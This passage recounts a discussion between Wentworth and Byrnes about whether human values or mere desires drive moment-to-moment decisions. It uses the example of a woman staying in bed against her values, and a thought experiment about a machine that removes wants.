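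Wentworth had thought that people's estimates of their values drive their decisions, but he noticed that people sometimes do things they know at the time are against their values. If their estimates drove their decisions, they could discover the conflict only later. He tentatively concluded that neither values nor estimates of them are directly connected to moment-to-moment decisions.

In the same discussion, Byrnes described a woman who is still in bed after her alarm, groaning. She will probably miss her train and have to walk to work in the cold rain. If asked whether staying in bed fit her values, she would say no, yet she isn't staying there by accident. Byrnes concluded that her desires conflict but her values don't. Another reader thought that her values do conflict, and that she doesn't endorse how the conflict is turning out.

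Wentworth counts even scratching an itchy nose as a minor value, while Byrnes calls it only a desire. To tell values from desires, Byrnes suggested imagining a machine that could remove a want instead of satisfying it. He would be happy for it to stop his nose itching, but if he really wanted children, he wouldn't be happy for it to remove that wish.

Wentworth changed his model because he was using "values" for something he thought he could already recognise in particular cases, as people could recognise gold before they knew what it was. If he had stipulated that "values" means whatever drives decisions, the woman in bed couldn't have been a problem for him, because he would have said that she valued staying there. In the essay he had complained that people's definitions of human values almost never match their own use of the phrase. Byrnes told him his definition didn't match either, because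 it picked out desires.

Cases like this can't settle a definition by themselves, since people may describe them differently. But no theorist can consistently hold both that a person's beliefs about her values determine everything she does and that she can knowingly act against them. Wentworth gave up the first claim. He lost little by doing so, because he can use another word, such as Byrnes's "valence", for whatever drives decisions.

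He still has to explain how values affect what people do, and he says he has many questions about how that part of his model works. The woman's values didn't get her out of bed this morning, but they may tomorrow if they lead her to put the alarm clock on the other side of the room tonight.
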